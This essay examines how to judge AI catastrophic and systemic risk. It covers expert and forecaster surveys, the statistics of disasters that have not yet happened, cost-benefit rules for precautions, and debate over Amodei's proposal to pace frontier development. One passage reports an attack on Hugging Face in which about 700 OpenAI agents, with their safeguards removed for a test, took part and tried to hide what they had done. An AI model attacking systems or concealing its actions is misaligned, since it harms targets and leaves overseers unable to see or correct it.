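The most commonly cited estimate is a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi note that this was the median answer in an early survey of machine learning researchers, and Katja Grace and colleagues got the same median when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed widely. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

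The same researchers agreed more about less extreme dangers. When asked about the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. People can therefore think extinction is unlikely and still be very worried about AI. But no survey question covered whether such harms would spread until an essential service failed, so the results don't measure how many experts consider AI a systemic risk.

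In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, one group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, a division close to the one between Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents. Even so, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts tended to know the least about the main ideas in AI safety research. This could be because knowledge increases concern, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject.

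"Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, have rated the risk lower than AI specialists have. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters put it at about 2%. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

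Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the lower forecasts of AI capability less, but it does not show that the specialists were right about catastrophe. A forecaster could underestimate how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and still be right that people will limit its power.

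## How should a risk be judged before the damage has occurred?

Estimates of AI's dangers differ widely, partly because the worst outcomes have not happened, so nobody can count them. No attack or accident involving AI has yet caused a weeks-long shutdown of a service that a whole country depends on. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing such a shutdown, and they can lose a great deal by spending too little or too much.

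### What four quiet years show

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so people have used capable language models widely for about four years. Suppose the chance of a disaster was the same in each of those years. If that chance was 53%, all four years would pass without a disaster 5% of the time, because

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

At the 95% level that statisticians commonly use, the record therefore rules out only a yearly chance above 53%. Medical researchers often use a shortcut, the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit at 3/n after n trials without a bad outcome. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. For four years, the rule would give 75%, so the exact formula is better here.

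The record is even less informative if AI is becoming more capable. If the chance of disaster doubled every year, four years without one would be compatible with a chance that started at 11% and reached 87% in the fourth year, and would put no upper limit on the chance in the fifth. By early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about three weeks. Nobody has yet seen what criminals would do with a downloadable model that could hack as well as Astra.

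However, 53% is not an estimate of the risk, because a record that cannot rule out a high risk is not evidence for one. Four years without a meteorite destroying a capital city are also compatible with a 53% yearly chance of that happening. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* similarly warns that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect of a medicine look more common than it is.

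The quiet years count against the highest estimates. They are about 15 times as likely if the yearly chance is 1% as if it is 50%. But they are only 1.04 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so they barely help to choose between those two figures. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance at the 95% level would take about 300 quiet years with no change in the technology.

The estimate therefore has to rely mostly on other knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how to include it. In the paper's example, a new dye for medical scans has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But an older dye causes a reaction in only 0.15% of patients, and doctors have reason to expect the new one to be similar. Including that expectation gives an estimated risk of 0.022% for the next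 patient, about 80 times lower than the limit.

The same method applies to years. If someone's initial opinion carries as much weight as a record of *a* disasters in *m* years, their estimate of the yearly risk after *n* more years without a disaster is *a*/(*m* + *n*). A person who starts at 20%, based on the equivalent of one disaster in five years, ends up at 11% after four years without one. A person who starts at 1%, based on the equivalent of one disaster in 100 years, ends up at 0.96%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same record, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than ten.

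Overestimating a probability to be safe can also make a real danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was no more than 0.023%. That upper limit implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the researchers' best estimate of the rate implied a 5.3% chance. A government that deliberately overestimated how often its missile-warning system gave false alarms would similarly underestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

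### Rare extremes and the average loss

Even a long record can give a poor idea of the average loss if much of the damage comes from very rare events. The chances in this table are invented. The largest loss is the $3.5 trillion that Lloyd's of London estimated for a major attack on a payment system.

| Kind of year | Chance | Loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
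| Bad | 9% | $10 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Very bad | 0.9% | $100 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Extreme | 0.1% | $3.5 trillion | $3.5 billion |

The average loss is $6.2 billion a year, and more than half of it comes from a kind of year that happens once in a thousand years. A 20-year record has a 98% chance of containing no such year, so averaging its losses would probably give less than half the true figure, even with correct arithmetic.

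Statisticians often describe losses like these with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). At α = 2, the average is twice the smallest loss, and losses at least a thousand times the smallest contribute only 0.1% of it. At α = 1.1, the average is 11 times the smallest loss, and about half of it comes from the one event in 2,000 that is at least a thousand times the smallest. If α is 1 or less, the average under this formula is infinite. Real losses are limited because the world has a finite amount to lose, but that limit may be far above any loss recorded so far.

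This is why both sides can find support in the same history, in which most years are ordinary. But the argument about extremes is easy to abuse, because anyone can make the average loss as large as they like by inventing a worse final row. The chance in that row therefore needs as much justification as the loss.

### What a precaution is worth

A simple rule is that a precaution is worth its cost if

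yearly chance × loss × share of the loss prevented > yearly cost

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution would prevent 20% of the loss. The precaution is then worth up to $2 billion a year.

| Yearly chance | Loss | Share prevented | Most it is worth paying each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | 20% | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 million |
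| 1% | $1 trillion | 2% | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 20% | $20 million |
| 5% | $3.5 trillion | 20% | $35 billion |

The last two rows could represent a sceptic and a worried official. Their estimates differ by a factor of 50 for the chance and 35 for the loss, so they disagree by a factor of 1,750 about what the same precaution is worth. Real disagreements can be this large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who held opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

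The rule also helps to compare the two errors. If a government spends $1 billion a year on an unnecessary precaution, it wastes $1 billion a year until it stops. If it spends nothing and a $1 trillion disaster happens, it loses the $200 billion that the precaution would have saved. The spending is therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.5%. A sceptic who thinks the chance is probably 0.1%, but might be 2%, has a reason to hesitate before rejecting the precaution.

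The rule values every dollar equally, which is a poor assumption when a loss would ruin a society. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model that gives extra weight to severe losses. It finds that even with a 1% risk of AI-caused extinction, a planner acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, currently several trillion dollars, to avoid it. But this estimate assumes that the spending would eliminate the risk, which no available safety programme can guarantee. Extinction is also much worse than a month without payments, so the result cannot justify the same spending on an ordinary systemic failure.

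### Forecasting something that has never happened

One way to estimate the inputs to the rule is to survey experts. In a survey from May and June 2026, experts gave a median 0.3% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The same panel thought that a less extreme but still major AI-driven harm was more likely than not by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Most of these experts therefore expect serious harm but not a catastrophe, although people often treat these as opposing views in public debate.

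In another method, called Delphi, experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi panel that did this over three rounds in late 2025. It adds that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable", which would normally make precautions compulsory. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. The 2026 survey's median for 2030 is far below that, though organisations differ about what counts as a catastrophe.

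The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test. This is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously on ordinary questions, but nobody can check their accuracy on a catastrophe decades away. If no such catastrophe occurs by 2030, forecasts of 0.3% and 3% will both look reasonable.

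The answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament are now known, which allows a partial check of its forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

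Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. That formula does well on rare events in most years but fails completely in a year when one happens. Most importantly for AI, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was not significantly related to how much long-term risk they expected. A good record on questions about next year is therefore a weak reason to prefer someone's estimate for 2100.

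Forecasts of AI's abilities have since continued to be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd finds that only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

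Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the previous year's forecasters were about right on test scores, underestimated revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. These results are a good reason to raise estimates of what AI will be able to do, but not to raise estimates of harm by the same amount, because harm also depends on who uses AI, how well defenders respond and how quickly services recover.

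### Thresholds, near misses and early signs

A government can decide in advance which abilities call for precautions and have models tested for them, without estimating the chance of a disaster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing of the largest models for risks in cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. Such testing doesn't have to wait for damage, but someone still has to choose the level of ability that triggers precautions, and the right level depends on how well potential targets can defend themselves.

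Near misses provide another kind of evidence. If a type of incident happens four times a year and one in 200 becomes a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.02 a year. If the fraction is one in 2,000, the expected number is 0.002. Investigators can count the incidents, but the fraction that would become disasters is much harder to estimate.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to judge a risk before the damage has occurred. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide what they had done. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals next time. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought that the media gave existential risk more attention than its likelihood deserved. OpenAI had removed the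 agents' safeguards for a test, so the danger from models in normal use may be smaller than the incident suggests, but the danger from attackers, who would remove the safeguards themselves, may be greater.

Leading indicators are measurements that should change before a disaster occurs. Useful ones here would include how long hospitals take to install patches, how far downloadable models lag behind the best ones, and how quickly services recover from outages. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasts include a more general indicator, the score of the best model on a combined index of capabilities. When the forecasting models assumed that this score would be higher in six months than they had predicted, their forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. These results suggest that faster progress matters, but that one better model should not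 drastically change anyone's view of the risk.

An indicator can settle an argument only if both sides agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise, either side can explain away evidence against its view, for example by treating a quiet year as luck or a serious incident as an exception. To find such indicators, the project with 22 participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most.

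### Resilience pays off under both views

Some precautions are worth buying whether or not AI is a systemic risk, because they also protect against storms, faulty updates and ordinary criminals. Suppose a country loses an average of $3 billion a year to outages unrelated to AI, and better backups would prevent 40% of that loss at a cost of $1 billion a year. The backups would save $1.2 billion a year, which is more than they cost even without counting any protection against AI-assisted attacks.

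*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, favors resilience, as do people who fear a systemic failure, because resilience measures don't require agreement about what AI will be able to do in 2030. These measures include offline copies of records, manual controls, spare suppliers and more trained responders.

But resilience does not protect against every risk. A second payment system does not help a president who has four minutes to judge a missile warning, and voters will not trust an offline copy of the election results if they distrust the people who made it. Hospitals and water companies may also take years to improve their defences, while the best AI models change every few months. People who think the defences will be ready too late therefore want to slow AI development as well.

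### Amodei's plan to slow development

In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", which means improving the most capable models more slowly without stopping work on them. His case included his forecast of an internet-wide botnet and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which could make progress too fast for safety research to follow. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too limited for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

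The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with governments' help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
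3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, particularly China, and to find ways of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei (2026) followed this at the end of November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for American legislation covering risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, as if developers were rolling "grim cosmic dice". This matters for calculating expected loss, because the probability of disaster depends on what developers and governments do.

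For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

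Some critics think the plan does too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

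These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since one company may lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

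Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States alone slowed down for a year or two, it could therefore lose its whole lead. China's cooperation is far from certain, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the September proposal a "Cold War tactic".

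Others distrust the people proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work in a company's offices would stay independent, because they could earn far more by joining its staff. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but they have legal authority. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may be a poor sales pitch.

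The November essay answers part of Karpf's objection by asking for a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. It also says that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes that position but still calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Even a law would leave open who pays the evaluators and where they work next.

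People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy have less reason to want these measures. Under the cost rule, the case for a measure depends heavily on the size of the loss. Suppose a slowdown costs $100 billion a year in delayed benefits and prevents 20% of the damage from a disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the slowdown is justified only if the yearly chance of disaster exceeds 50%. If it would cost $10 trillion, the chance need only exceed 5%. Compulsory testing costs much less than a general slowdown, so someone could sensibly support testing and reject a slowdown.

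### The costs of calling too much systemic

Treating a modest risk as systemic takes staff away from other work, because a label such as the EU's triggers testing, reporting and security duties. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that mostly required companies to disclose their safety practices, and it asked for binding tests only once the risks were clearer. The danger of waiting, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until they have become difficult to control.

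The fixed cost of testing also favours large companies. If testing a model costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. If small developers give up, more hospitals and banks will depend on the same few models, and a single flaw can disable more of them at once. A rule meant to reduce systemic risk could therefore increase it. Exempting smaller developers would help, as long as their models were not equally dangerous.

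Power can also concentrate in government. An official who can block a model might use that authority to punish a company for its politics, so Amodei wants the authority limited to specific risks and subject to a defined procedure. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks risk assessment is still too crude to avoid disputed judgements.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. The same models can find flaws in hospital software before criminals do, so restricting them may leave hospitals exposed for longer. A fair estimate of the harm from a slowdown has to include the people who would die because of it, although nobody will be able to identify them.

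Officials who warn too often may lose the public's trust, but even officials with good judgement will raise some false alarms. If preparing for an attack costs 5% of the damage it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. Officials who prepare each time the chance is 6% will be right to do so, yet about 94 of every 100 attacks they prepare for will never happen. People who heard only "catastrophe" each time will reasonably stop listening. If the officials had published the 6% figure, with a date and a description of what they expected, people could check whether about six in every hundred warnings came true.
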